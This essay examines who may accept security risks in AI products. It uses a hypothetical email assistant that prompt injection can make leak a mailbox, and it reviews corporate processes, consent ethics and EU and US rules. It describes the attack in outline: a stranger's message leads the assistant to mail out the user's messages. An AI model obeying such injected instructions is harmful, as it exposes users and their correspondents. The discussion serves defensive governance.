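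When OpenAI's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware made this a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. NIST deals with a conflict of interest by giving the decision to a different person, while this rule leaves the decision with the directors and limits what they may consider. The rule is harder to enforce, because anyone can check whether two roles belong to two people, but nobody can see why a director voted to launch. It also applies only to directors, not to every executive who has a say in a release.

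These arrangements probably wouldn't cover the email assistant, because the framework's two thresholds, High and Critical, depend on a model's capabilities. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones, so this "Critical" is unrelated to a finding's severity rating. A stranger can empty a mailbox through an assistant whose model is far below both thresholds.

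Under its framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If a tester found a reliable way past the filters that stop such a model from helping with cyberattacks, the Safety Advisory Group would have to reconsider whether the safeguards were sufficient. But a laboratory also needs an exception process for ordinary findings. OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as the foundation for managing "the most serious risks", and approving a model under it does not settle whether a product built on that model is fit to launch.

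OpenAI may soon change the details. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework. Alex Goryachev, relaying a Financial Times report on his personal website, writes that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team the same month and gave its work to senior staff in other groups, but that the evaluations continue. If this second-hand account is right, the change still matters for anyone who relies on an advisory group, because the group's advice can only be as good as the evidence that other people have time to collect for it.

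### The case for the product owner

Most of these rules stop the product owner from making the final decision on serious risks, but there are good arguments for letting the owner make it.

A launch decision weighs a risk against a benefit, and the product owner usually knows the benefit best. The reviewer can show that the email assistant leaks a mailbox, but probably can't say how many customers are waiting for the assistant or what they will do without it. If their employees would otherwise paste confidential mail into an unapproved chatbot, delaying the launch might make leaks more likely. NIST describes weighing security and privacy against mission and business needs as "paramount", and it looks for authorizing officials among people with a budget or a mission, who are more like product owners than security engineers.

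A product owner with a budget can also reduce the risk, by moving engineers onto the problem or dropping a feature to make time for a repair. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse can do neither, and may not know that these options exist.

Having one person sign also makes it clear afterwards who is accountable for the decision. If the decision passes through an advisory group, a leadership team and a board committee, each can blame the others. Someone who expects to be blamed personally may also read the finding more carefully than one of several committee members would.

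The final argument is against letting the security team decide. People blame a security team for breaches and rarely thank it for a successful launch, so refusing is always its safest choice. Product teams that expect a refusal will try to avoid the review. Microsoft's 2012 guide lists causes of immediate failure that include falsely claiming a project is exempt from the security requirements and releasing it without the proper sign-off. Microsoft probably listed these because teams had tried them. A product that skips review has fewer findings but is no safer.

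### What the product owner stands to gain

The product owner's incentives are just as skewed as the security team's, in the opposite direction, and the effect can be large. Suppose that launching the email assistant now is worth $1 million more to the company than launching in three months, after a redesign that would remove the leak. If a customer's mailbox leaks during those three months, the company will lose $20 million. The company should launch now only if the chance of a leak is below 5% ($1 million divided by $20 million).

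The product owner will receive a $50,000 bonus for launching on time and would lose perhaps $100,000 in pay and career prospects after a leak, so launching is worthwhile for the owner as long as the chance of a leak is below 50%. The head of security would lose the same $100,000 but gains nothing from the launch, so any chance of a leak is a reason to refuse. The company should accept the risk only when the chance is below 5%. The owner therefore has a personal reason to accept risks between 5% and 50% that the company should refuse, while the head of security has a personal reason to refuse even the risks that the company should accept.

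Most people are more conscientious than this calculation assumes. But nobody knows the real chance of a leak, and even a decent person can choose the convenient end of a range. The range for prompt injection is wide. After 720 failed attacks on auto mode, the upper bound on the success rate was about 0.4% per attempt if the runs were independent, or about 4% if repeating a scenario gave the testers no new information. Neither figure covers newly designed attacks. A product owner can pick a low figure without lying, but it will be too low more often than too high.

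This weakens the argument from accountability, because signing makes the owner consider a loss of $100,000 rather than $20 million. It also weakens the argument from the budget, because the owner's budget pays for engineers but could not cover the leak. The argument from knowledge still holds, but it only shows that whoever decides should hear from the owner. Microsoft's joint report to management does this well by presenting the business reason and the security risk to an executive together.

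### What the product owner cannot see

A product owner also sees only one product, and better incentives would not change that. Mailboxes receive password-reset messages, so an attacker who can read a user's mail through the assistant may be able to take over that user's accounts in other systems, including ones that belong to other teams. The assistant's owner may not know which systems those are, and the owners of those systems haven't agreed to the risk.

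Risks that look small one at a time can also add up. Suppose ten product owners each accept a risk with a 5% chance of causing a serious breach within a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Few boards would knowingly accept a 40% chance, even though each owner may have stayed within a sensible limit for a single product.

NIST deals with both problems by requiring somebody to look at the whole organisation. Authorizing officials must consider how a system depends on other systems, and they consult the senior risk official before deciding. If an agency has several authorizing officials, they report their decisions so that others can compare each one with the agency's total risk. GitLab's central log of exceptions could serve the same purpose if someone regularly reads it as a whole.

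### One low finding and one critical one

The strength of these arguments depends on the finding. Suppose the reviewer of the email assistant had also noticed that an error page reveals a software component's version number. That might save an attacker a few minutes, and the reviewer rates the finding low. The published processes would treat the two findings as follows.

| Process | Version number on an error page (low) | Leaking mailbox (critical) |
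|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | The authorizing official accepts it as part of the system's residual risk; the owner may argue that it is harmless | The authorizing official decides, possibly with conditions or for a short test period |
| Microsoft's 2012 guide | The team fixes it, or asks for an exception if the ban on known vulnerabilities leaves room for one | Nobody releases the product until the team fixes the leak or higher management decides |
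| Microsoft's current advice | If it breaks a policy, a manager at the level set for low risks decides | A manager at the level set for critical risks decides, for a limited time and with a remediation plan |
| GitLab | If it breaks a policy, the policy owner decides after the first approval | The same, with a possible appeal to the chief executive and chief financial officer |
| OpenAI's framework | Outside its scope | Probably outside its scope |

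The product owner should be able to sign for the version number, because the owner has little to gain by accepting the risk and the company has little to lose. NIST's rule looks too strict here for an ordinary company. Sending every such finding to an executive would also do harm, because an executive who has signed 200 trivial acceptances may grow as careless as the developers in Anthropic's study and sign the next one without reading it.

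The owner's authority should still have limits. Somebody else has to rate the finding, because the rating determines who may sign. With the email assistant, a confirmation click would be enough to lower the rating. Somebody also has to check whether the weakness matters elsewhere. A version number is trivial only until an attacker learns how to break into that version, which is a good reason to record the acceptance and give it an expiry date.

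For the leaking mailbox, the same arguments count against letting the product owner accept the risk. The possible loss is far larger than anything the owner could answer for, and the leak may reach systems that belong to other people. The owner should write the case for launching, and an executive responsible for all the affected systems should decide. That executive will know less about the assistant than the owner does and will depend on a summary, so the security staff need to give the executive their own account, unedited by the product team. The launch should wait until the executive decides.

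The executive might still accept the risk, and on the invented figures that would make sense if the chance of a leak were below 5%. But the $20 million covers only the company's losses. It excludes those of the customers whose mail would leak and of everyone who had written to them.

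## Whether anyone can accept a risk that others bear

Suppose the right executive signs for the email assistant's leak. The executive has followed the company's rules, but those rules only divide authority among people who work there. The customers whose mail might leak never gave the executive a say over their losses, and neither did the people who wrote to them. It is doubtful that anyone at the company, whatever their rank, can accept the risk without their agreement. For the product owner, the argument runs as follows:

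1. Accepting a risk means agreeing to bear a possible loss.
2. Only the risk bearer (whoever suffers the loss if the risk comes true) can agree to that, or someone the bearer has authorised.
3. A leak from an AI product falls largely on its users and on the people who wrote to them.
4. Those people have not authorised the product owner to agree for them.
5. So the product owner can decide to impose the risk on them, but can't accept it for them.

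If the first four statements are true, the fifth follows, and it applies to the executive and the board too. But all four are open to objections, some of them good.

### What the signer agrees to

In much security writing, accepting a risk means agreeing to live with the loss. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* calls acceptance a deliberate decision to live with a risk. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* describes it as a decision to accept the costs of something going wrong. The company that signed to accept the risk of its $2,000 reception computer being stolen did this, because it owned the computer and would bear the loss.

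The more formal definition requires only a recorded decision, regardless of who would suffer the loss. Under that definition, the product owner can accept anybody's risk, and the first premise is false. But anyone who adopts it gives up the usual reasons for letting a manager sign. *The Role of the Risk Sin Eater*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, says that someone from the enterprise must accept a risk because the enterprise will have to deal with the result. Help Net Security's *Don’t accept risk with a pocket veto* (2018) asks for a signer with "some skin in the game", since anyone else could accept all kinds of risk to save time and money. For example, if an attack would cost the e-commerce unit its sales, that unit has to take part in the decision. By the same reasoning, a decision about leaking mailboxes should involve the people whose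 mail is in them.

A 2014 book by Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), has an example of the looser usage. In a sample table, which appears in O'Reilly's *Trade-Offs When Addressing Threats*, a software maker accepts the risk of physical tampering because it doesn't own the hardware, and documents this on its website. That may be sensible, but the maker has only decided not to prevent a loss that the hardware's owner would bear. The book's contents list, on the bookseller Kriso's site, has separate headings for acceptance by the business and by the user, and the argument depends on that distinction.

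### Why risk bearers can't all have a veto

Every product imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. If that were always wrong, nobody could launch anything. Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that if people needed the actual consent of everyone they endanger, you could stop anyone from driving in your town, and your neighbours could stop you from heating your house with coal.

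One solution is to ignore risks below some small probability. Hansson, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, doubts that a theory of rights can supply the threshold. People who think that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights set no minimum on the harm that counts, so they have no principled way to set a minimum probability either.

Another approach is to add up all the benefits and risks and launch if the benefits are larger, whoever gets them. Hansson says most risk analysis works this way. It treats endangering someone else for some advantage as morally equal to endangering yourself for the same advantage. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* calls this a problem for utilitarian theory in general. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden that benefits the country as a whole, while its neighbours bear the entire health risk and get a much smaller share of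 the money.

Hansson therefore starts from a right that others can sometimes override, which is the right not to have other people expose you to a risk of harm, such as damage to your health or property. He then tries out five rules for when they may do so. Somebody may expose you to a risk only if:

1. a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it;
2. a greater benefit to you outweighs it;
3. you benefit in that way, or several people share the same risk under a system that benefits you more than it endangers you;
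4. the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage;
5. that system is also equitable.

The first rule permits the Swedish factory, and the second would stop nearly all traffic. Allowing people to share the same risk permits driving, since each driver endangers the others and gains from the same freedom. The fourth rule also covers exchanges of different risks, as when you live near a factory that makes my goods and I live near one that makes yours. But this rule would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson adds a fairness requirement to rule that out.

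Ordinary email probably passes Hansson's last test. Anyone who writes to a clinic risks a criminal breaking into its mail server, and in return gets cheap, fast correspondence on much the same terms as everyone else. An assistant with a known leak is harder to defend. The patient might get a quicker reply, but the clinic could provide most of that benefit with an assistant that can't send mail. Letting the assistant send mail adds to the patient's risk, while the added convenience goes mostly to the clinic's staff.

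So the objection does not refute the second premise, but it weakens what follows from it. The company can't agree on the patient's behalf, yet it may sometimes have good enough reasons to expose the patient anyway. It then has to justify exposing this particular patient, not just show that the launch is worthwhile overall. How good the reasons must be is unclear. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and an executive could not derive a maximum probability from it. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond philosophical sketches.

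### Who gains and who loses from a launch

The third premise, that users and their correspondents bear most of the loss, is true only for some findings. If an attacker could copy the company's own model, the company would bear most of the loss and could accept that risk in the full sense. If a mailbox leaks, the company suffers too, but most of the loss falls on the people whose messages are exposed.

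Companies can easily overlook that people outside the company may bear the risk. *(Managing) risky business* (Lipner, 2018) gives the product team's manager final authority to accept risk, after a security manager of equal rank has made sure that the product manager understands it. Lipner, who headed the software industry group SAFECode, says this usually produces sound decisions without conflict. That may be true, but both managers work for the same company, and Lipner counts the harm an attack can do as part of the risk without asking who suffers it.

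Shostack saw the effect at Microsoft, where he used to work. His January 2026 post on Shostack + Friends, *Bitlocker, the FBI, and Risk*, discusses a report that Microsoft gave the FBI keys to suspects' laptops, which were locked with BitLocker, its disk encryption. Microsoft held backup keys so that people who lost theirs could still reach their files. The company had plenty of data on support calls about lost keys and few cases of police access, and Shostack admits that he never had a great counter-argument. He still thinks the risk to Microsoft took precedence over the risk to people trying to keep their data secret. Users bear both losses, but the ones who lost their files called Microsoft and blamed it. Shostack concludes that companies should be explicit about who bears a risk, and that a standard requiring them to "make risk decisions" may not work as intended unless it specifies whose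 risk.

A delay can also hurt users. In *Risk Management and Threat Modeling* (Shostack + Friends), Shostack says executives mostly choose between two ways of serving customers. The three-month redesign would protect the email assistant's customers from the leak but leave them without the product in the meantime.

If the company counts what customers would lose in a leak, it should also count what they would gain from an early launch. The table adds invented figures for everyone else to the company's break-even calculation.

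| | Gain from launching now | Loss if mail leaks | Expected result at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Customers | $1.5 million | $10 million | $1 million gain |
| People who wrote to them | $0 | $20 million | $1 million loss |
| Total | $2.5 million | $50 million | $0 |

The launch as a whole still breaks even at a 5% chance, because the customers' expected gain equals the correspondents' expected loss. At any lower chance the launch has a net expected benefit, but the correspondents still lose at any chance above zero. The harm from delay is therefore a fair argument to put to customers, who can weigh the wait against the leak if someone tells them about both, but not to the people who wrote to them. The table also leaves out the assistant that only reads and summarises, which might be ready now.

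In *Risky Business*, Gaynor accepts "let the business decide" for marginal choices, but calls it indefensible to launch a product that holds a lot of sensitive personal data with no multi-factor authentication for administrators and no plan to add it. Likewise, a lawyer doesn't just describe the risks and leave the choice to a client who wants to delete emails after an order to preserve them. The comparison with a lawyer fits multi-factor authentication, a standard protection that any company can add, more easily than it fits prompt injection. A security team can still refuse the combination of powers that lets a stranger empty a mailbox. Gaynor would then expect the team to help find an acceptable alternative, having seen too many teams with a veto grow lazy about justifying their demands.

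### Paying for the harm afterwards

If the company paid for all the harm, it would bear the loss itself and could accept the risk. *infosec risk shifting and consumers* (2007) describes the opposite case, in which an imaginary company decides that two-factor authentication isn't worth its cost. Thieves then steal and misuse customer data in a way that two-factor authentication could have prevented. If the customers have no recourse, the company has shifted its residual risk to them.

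The company is unlikely to compensate people fully for leaked mail, partly because money can't make a letter about an illness or a divorce private again, and partly because the company often couldn't tell whom to pay. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 fall ill, about 10 of them would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can tell which. A leak could create the same problem. If 10 of 1,000 correspondents would have lost money to fraud anyway and the leak raises the number to 15, the company can't tell which five the leak harmed. It could pay all 15, but only if it knew who had written to the mailbox and what had happened to them since.

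Hansson adds in a note that a good reason for exposing someone to a risk should override that person's right not to be exposed, without cancelling it. The company may therefore owe the victims something even if it was right to launch. Paying them would be decent, but it wouldn't mean they had agreed to the risk.

### What informed agreement would take

A company can transfer a loss to people who have no idea that it has done so. This weakens the obvious reply to the fourth premise, that users authorised the company when they accepted its terms. Shostack + Associates' guide lists terms of service as one way to transfer a risk. vtrandy, in *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Part 2/4)*, argues that licence agreements push much of the operational and financial risk onto customers, who often find switching expensive. Goldschmidt (2011) suggests that customers may buy insecure products because they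 can't judge security, so all products look equal to them. Vendors also control what customers hear. According to Cruz (2016), legal, business and marketing interests shape the decision to disclose. Vendors may be especially willing to disclose problems to clients who have signed non-disclosure agreements, since those clients can't discuss them publicly.

For a user's agreement to count, the user would have to know about the finding, have a real alternative and be able to withdraw.

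The notice should say that a stranger's message can make the assistant send that stranger the user's mail, even if the user never opens the message. "AI can make mistakes" would not tell the user this. The company can explain the risk without publishing the reviewer's attack. *Publish your TM* goes further and urges software makers to publish their threat models, so that customers and end users better understand a product's security.

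The odds are harder to explain honestly. According to SC Media's *OWASP Global AppSec*, Shostack told a conference in November 2025 that nobody can properly measure an incident's likelihood or impact before it happens. The company can report how many test attacks failed and add that a new attack might succeed. People often agree to poorly understood dangers, but they should know that they are doing so.

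Users have a real alternative only if they can refuse without losing something they depend on. An employee who can keep reading mail in the old program has one, but an employee whose job requires the assistant does not. vtrandy describes a household with even less choice. A survivor of domestic violence installs a smart lock for safety, but the vendor shipped it with a default password that the household cannot meaningfully change, and the lock opens for the wrong person.

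To withdraw, people must be able to turn the assistant off and end its access to old mail as well as new. Withdrawing only prevents future leaks, so the company needs to ask permission before the assistant first reads the mailbox.

A start-up warning, such as the one in Google's coding tool Antigravity, could meet all these conditions only if it described the actual danger, the user could decline it and still do the work, and a leak could expose only the user's own data. Even then, a click is poor evidence that the user understood. The developers in Anthropic's study seldom refused even a plainly dangerous command, and a notice shown on the first day is easier to ignore. For an email assistant, the warning also reaches too few people, because the user's correspondents never see it.

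### Three versions of the email assistant

| Version | Who could give informed agreement | Who remains unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Used only by the team that built it | Team members, if they are free to refuse; the company, for its own secrets | Everyone else who writes to the team |
| Sold to a firm whose administrator enables it | The firm, for its own information, if the vendor discloses the finding | Employees, unless the firm asks them; everyone outside the firm who writes to them |
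| Switched on for the public | Nobody, unless the company asks users first | Users and everyone who writes to them |

The builders know the weakness better than anyone and can go back to an ordinary mail program. Their agreement can be close to ideal, unless the product owner who wants volunteers also decides their bonuses. But job applicants, suppliers and relatives also write to them, and would not know that a prototype was reading their messages.

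In the version sold to a firm, the administrator may be authorised to act for others. The New Zealand Government's *Security ownership in all service models* says that government organisations always own the risks to their information when they use a cloud service, and that a risk owner inside the organisation should be responsible for accepting or reducing them. A private firm could follow the same rule and accept the possible loss of its own plans and price lists, but it has no authority to accept the loss of a supplier's confidential drafts, which it may have promised to protect. Employees expect their employer to make decisions about work mail, but they have hardly authorised it to risk a message from their doctor that arrives in their work inbox.

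Client firms can also fail to protect other people's data. ISACA's *Addressing Shared Risk in Products Application Vulnerability Assessments* describes a provider of wealth-management software whose clients might not want security fixes because their industry is cautious about change and cares more about business features. The US military gives users a more direct say by requiring their representative to agree before it accepts a serious hazard, but an email assistant's users seldom have a representative.

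The public version exposes the most people to the risk and involves the least consent from them. If the assistant is on by default, some users won't know it exists. The company can fix this by leaving the assistant off until each user has read about the finding and chosen to turn it on, though fewer people would then use it.

No version gets the agreement of outside correspondents, and it is hard to see how one could. A notice at the foot of a reply reaches people only after they have first written, and the mailbox may already hold years of older messages. The company has to justify exposing these people without their agreement, and its justification is weak if removing a feature would have spared them. At a minimum, the risk register entry should name the groups that would bear the loss and record which of them agreed, not only that the company accepted the risk.

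## Laws and rules that limit what a company may accept

Outsiders who email a customer have no say in the email assistant's launch, but legislators can act for them by limiting what the company may decide. Five rules come closest to doing this. The American one is an order to government agencies, and the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. Some of the most important provisions do not apply yet.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
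|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that sell software or connected hardware in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| US directive BOD 26-04 | Federal civilian agencies | Some duties since 10 June 2026, the full set of deadlines from 7 December 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign it | Since 2025 |
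| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 36 | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | Since May 2018 |

### The EU's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of software and connected hardware. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to make products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A manufacturer that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody attacks the product.

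Nobody at the company can waive the rule, whatever their rank, and neither can a customer. The same annex lets a business customer agree to a tailor-made product without secure default settings, but it makes no such exception for known exploitable vulnerabilities. The launch would therefore be unlawful even if the customer fully understood the leak and agreed to it.

The ban covers only vulnerabilities that the manufacturer knows about and that an adversary can use effectively under practical operational conditions. The second condition is roughly the Act's definition of "exploitable". The leak in the email assistant meets both conditions, because the reviewer has told the company about it and has shown it working with an ordinary message.

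Under that definition, a compensating control can take a product out of the ban only if it makes the attack impractical in normal use. Removing the assistant's ability to send data out would probably do that. A company relying on a filter that stops most attacks would have a much weaker case, because an attacker's script can send hundreds of messages in minutes.

It is less clear whether the ban covers prompt injection in general. I expect regulators to prefer a narrow reading, under which the ban covers only weaknesses that somebody has demonstrated in the product. The requirements in Annex I apply on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and it is hard to say that an adversary can effectively use a general susceptibility before anyone has found an attack. A broader reading would forbid nearly every agent that handles untrusted text, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability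 includes a "susceptibility" and every company that sells an agent knows that its product is susceptible to attacks nobody has written yet.

The narrower reading still covers the email assistant, though under it the company may be tempted to block the reviewer's exact message and declare the vulnerability fixed. That shouldn't satisfy a regulator if a reworded message works, because the reviewer found a route from a stranger's email to the user's outbox, and the wording of one message is a small part of that route.

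A company's duties depend on when a vulnerability is discovered. *Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch*, by the compliance company Sorena AI, summarizes an FAQ that the European Commission published in January 2026. According to the summary, the ban applies when the manufacturer places the product on the market. After that, separate duties to handle vulnerabilities apply for as long as the manufacturer must support the product. The reviewer found the leak two weeks before launch, so the company would have to deal with it first. If the reviewer had found it two weeks after launch, the company would have had to address it without delay but would not have broken the ban.

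This gives a company a reason not to look too hard for security flaws just before a launch. The Act partly counters this by requiring a risk assessment and regular security tests, but a company can meet both requirements with a fairly gentle test. Anyone who checks compliance should therefore ask when someone last seriously tried to break the product.

The Commission published longer guidance on 27 July 2026. It is not binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to look to it, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had asked for changes to the draft. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the greater flexibility that manufacturers now have in managing vulnerabilities. But guidance can only interpret the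 Act, so it can't add a waiver that the Act lacks. This guidance changes no obligation or date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

Whether the Act covers the email assistant depends on how the company delivers it. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that the Act covers a software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. If users install an app or plug-in that needs the company's servers to work, those servers count as part of the product. If users only open a website, the assistant is probably a pure cloud service, which other EU security rules cover instead. An outsider could steal the same mail in either case, so this is a poor distinction for the people whose mail leaks.

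The ban also does not apply to a product launched before 11 December 2027, such as one launched in 2026, unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Security fixes alone will not usually count as a substantial modification, but adding new tools to an agent might. The Act also lets a company release unfinished software for testing, for a limited period and with a clear notice that the software does not comply.

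The reporting duties already apply. Once a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reviewer's demonstration doesn't trigger these duties, because the reviewer is not a malicious actor. If a criminal used the leak after launch, the company would also have to inform the affected users, though this Act does not require it to inform the people who had written to those users.

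### Deadlines for US agencies

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04) concerns systems that are already running. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued it on 10 June 2026 to make federal civilian agencies fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly and let them postpone minor ones. It covers vulnerabilities with a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of known flaws.

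The urgency of a repair depends on the answers to four questions, which appear in the directive's text as reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*:

- Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the vulnerability in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have actually used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
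- Does a successful attack give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency decides only whether its own system is exposed. This division is sensible because the people who would have to do the repair can't quietly lower the rating.

The four answers have 16 possible combinations. The security firm Tenable, which sells tools for this kind of work, sorts them into five groups in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

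| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs that an attacker has already broken in | In the catalogue, and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not in the catalogue, but exposed, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other vulnerabilities in the catalogue, and some dangerous ones outside it |
| 60 days | Not exposed, but automatable, with partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors |

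Tenable says the strictest deadline applies even to systems that outsiders cannot reach, whereas CISA (2026) emphasises publicly exposed systems in an August bulletin, so an agency should check the directive's table for the deadline on unexposed systems. An agency gets more time if it takes a system off the internet, and less if CISA adds the vulnerability to the catalogue.

This procedure suits an ordinary bug in AI software. In June 2026, CISA listed a flaw in LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models. The flaw let any logged-in user run commands on LiteLLM's host machine. According to *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)*, a copy of the catalogue on CVEFeed.io, the entry linked to the developers' security advisory and a newer release. Agencies had 14 days to act under the older directive, which BOD 26-04 replaced two days later.

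Agencies have had to follow the deadlines for catalogued vulnerabilities since June. By 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, they must also meet the deadlines for everything else in the table and label every system that outsiders can reach. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". A Verizon report cited by Tenable gives that view some support. It found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025, with a median repair time of 43 days. But Tenable reports that when CISA tried the new system at one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If other agencies have a similar mix, they can probably meet the three-day deadline by postponing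 most of the rest.

### When an agency cannot patch

Wiley Rein points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address vulnerabilities with no available patch. But the directive counts a vulnerability as remediated if the agency patches it, decommissions the system or eliminates the problem in some other way. This implies that an agency without a patch can comply by decommissioning the system. Several of the June catalogue entries contain a similar instruction to stop using a product if no mitigation is available.

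CISA also tells agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty applying a patch. But the directive has no procedure for an agency's own officials to accept the risk and keep running the system past the deadline. Even the authorizing official, who accepts the system's residual risk under NIST's framework, cannot extend the deadline under the directive.

CISA's catalogue may omit some prompt injection attacks that criminals are using. CISA adds a vulnerability only if it has a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation and clear mitigation guidance. If nobody could offer clear guidance for such an attack, it might never be listed, and agencies would have to treat it as if there were no known exploitation. Advice to disable a feature might count as clear guidance, in which case fewer attacks would be left out.

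BOD 26-04 would not stop the company from launching the email assistant. It could matter to an agency that used the assistant if the leak had a CVE identifier, as EchoLeak did. The leak would probably count as exposed and automatable, because an outsider can reach the assistant by email and a script can send the messages.

CISA would find it harder to decide how much control the attacker gets. Under the directive, an attack that only occasionally yields total control counts as partial control only if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. That exception doesn't fit email, where an attacker can easily make repeated attempts. The control might still be partial, because the leak gives the attacker the mail but perhaps not full control of the assistant. CISA would have a better case for calling the control total if the mailbox reliably revealed login credentials.

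The company could face similar rules if it sold the assistant to agencies as a cloud service. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies such services, announced in a June notice that providers must adopt its matching rules by 7 December 2026. Providers that miss the date can keep their certification under a correction plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's rules are stricter in one respect, since providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't.

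FedRAMP's rules are also more flexible than CISA's. A provider doesn't have to remove a vulnerability completely if it reduces it until attackers can no longer automate attacks on it or reach it over the internet. It can also miss a deadline for a catalogued vulnerability if it has valid technical reasons. A provider could cite the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection, but that would explain only why the weakness remains, and FedRAMP could still ask why the provider had left the sending feature on.

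### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice regulates risk acceptance more directly than any of the other rules, but only for a narrow set of risks. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

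Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria are normally risk tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must also add a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities, the model is later improved, or attackers get around its safeguards.

Suppose a developer sets a risk tier that requires stronger safeguards for any model scoring at least 60% on a test of cyberattack skills, and its new model scores 54%. If earlier tests have understated such scores by up to 10 points, a 10-point margin would be reasonable, and the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. But the Code requires only that the margin be appropriate and sets no figures, so a developer that wants to launch can argue for a small margin.

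Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first take measures to make them acceptable and keep them so. Depending on what is necessary, these may include restricting the release, withholding, withdrawing or recalling the model, or adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. A deadline for a later repair would not be enough, because the risks must be acceptable before the developer proceeds.

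Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in a report to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and how it made the decision. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Recording such conditions would improve an ordinary risk register. For example, a company that accepted the email assistant's leak because the attack worked only once in 1,000 attempts could write down that it will reconsider the decision if someone finds a more reliable attack, even if the acceptance has not yet expired.

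Most security findings in AI products fall outside these measures. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and to harms that can spread on a large scale. The email assistant's leak, for example, doesn't depend on a highly capable model. The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

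Thousands of products may use the same model, so an attack on one could work on many. That could increase the scale of the harm, but it doesn't show that the risk comes from advanced capabilities. A clearer example of such a risk would be an injected instruction that turned a highly capable agent against other companies' networks, because much of the damage would depend on the model's skill. These measures apply to the model's developer, so they don't normally bind a company that builds its assistant on someone else's model.

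### Residual risk in high-risk AI systems

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Because it has to consider the people the system affects, it can't treat a leak as acceptable just because the company could afford it.

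In reaching that judgement, the article also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to use other controls, where appropriate, for those it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give information to the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. If a safer design was feasible, a provider could not leave a dangerous feature on and only describe it in the manual.

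Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The Act sets no maximum probability of harm, and most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. A regulator can challenge the provider's judgement later, but the provider doesn't usually need permission to launch.

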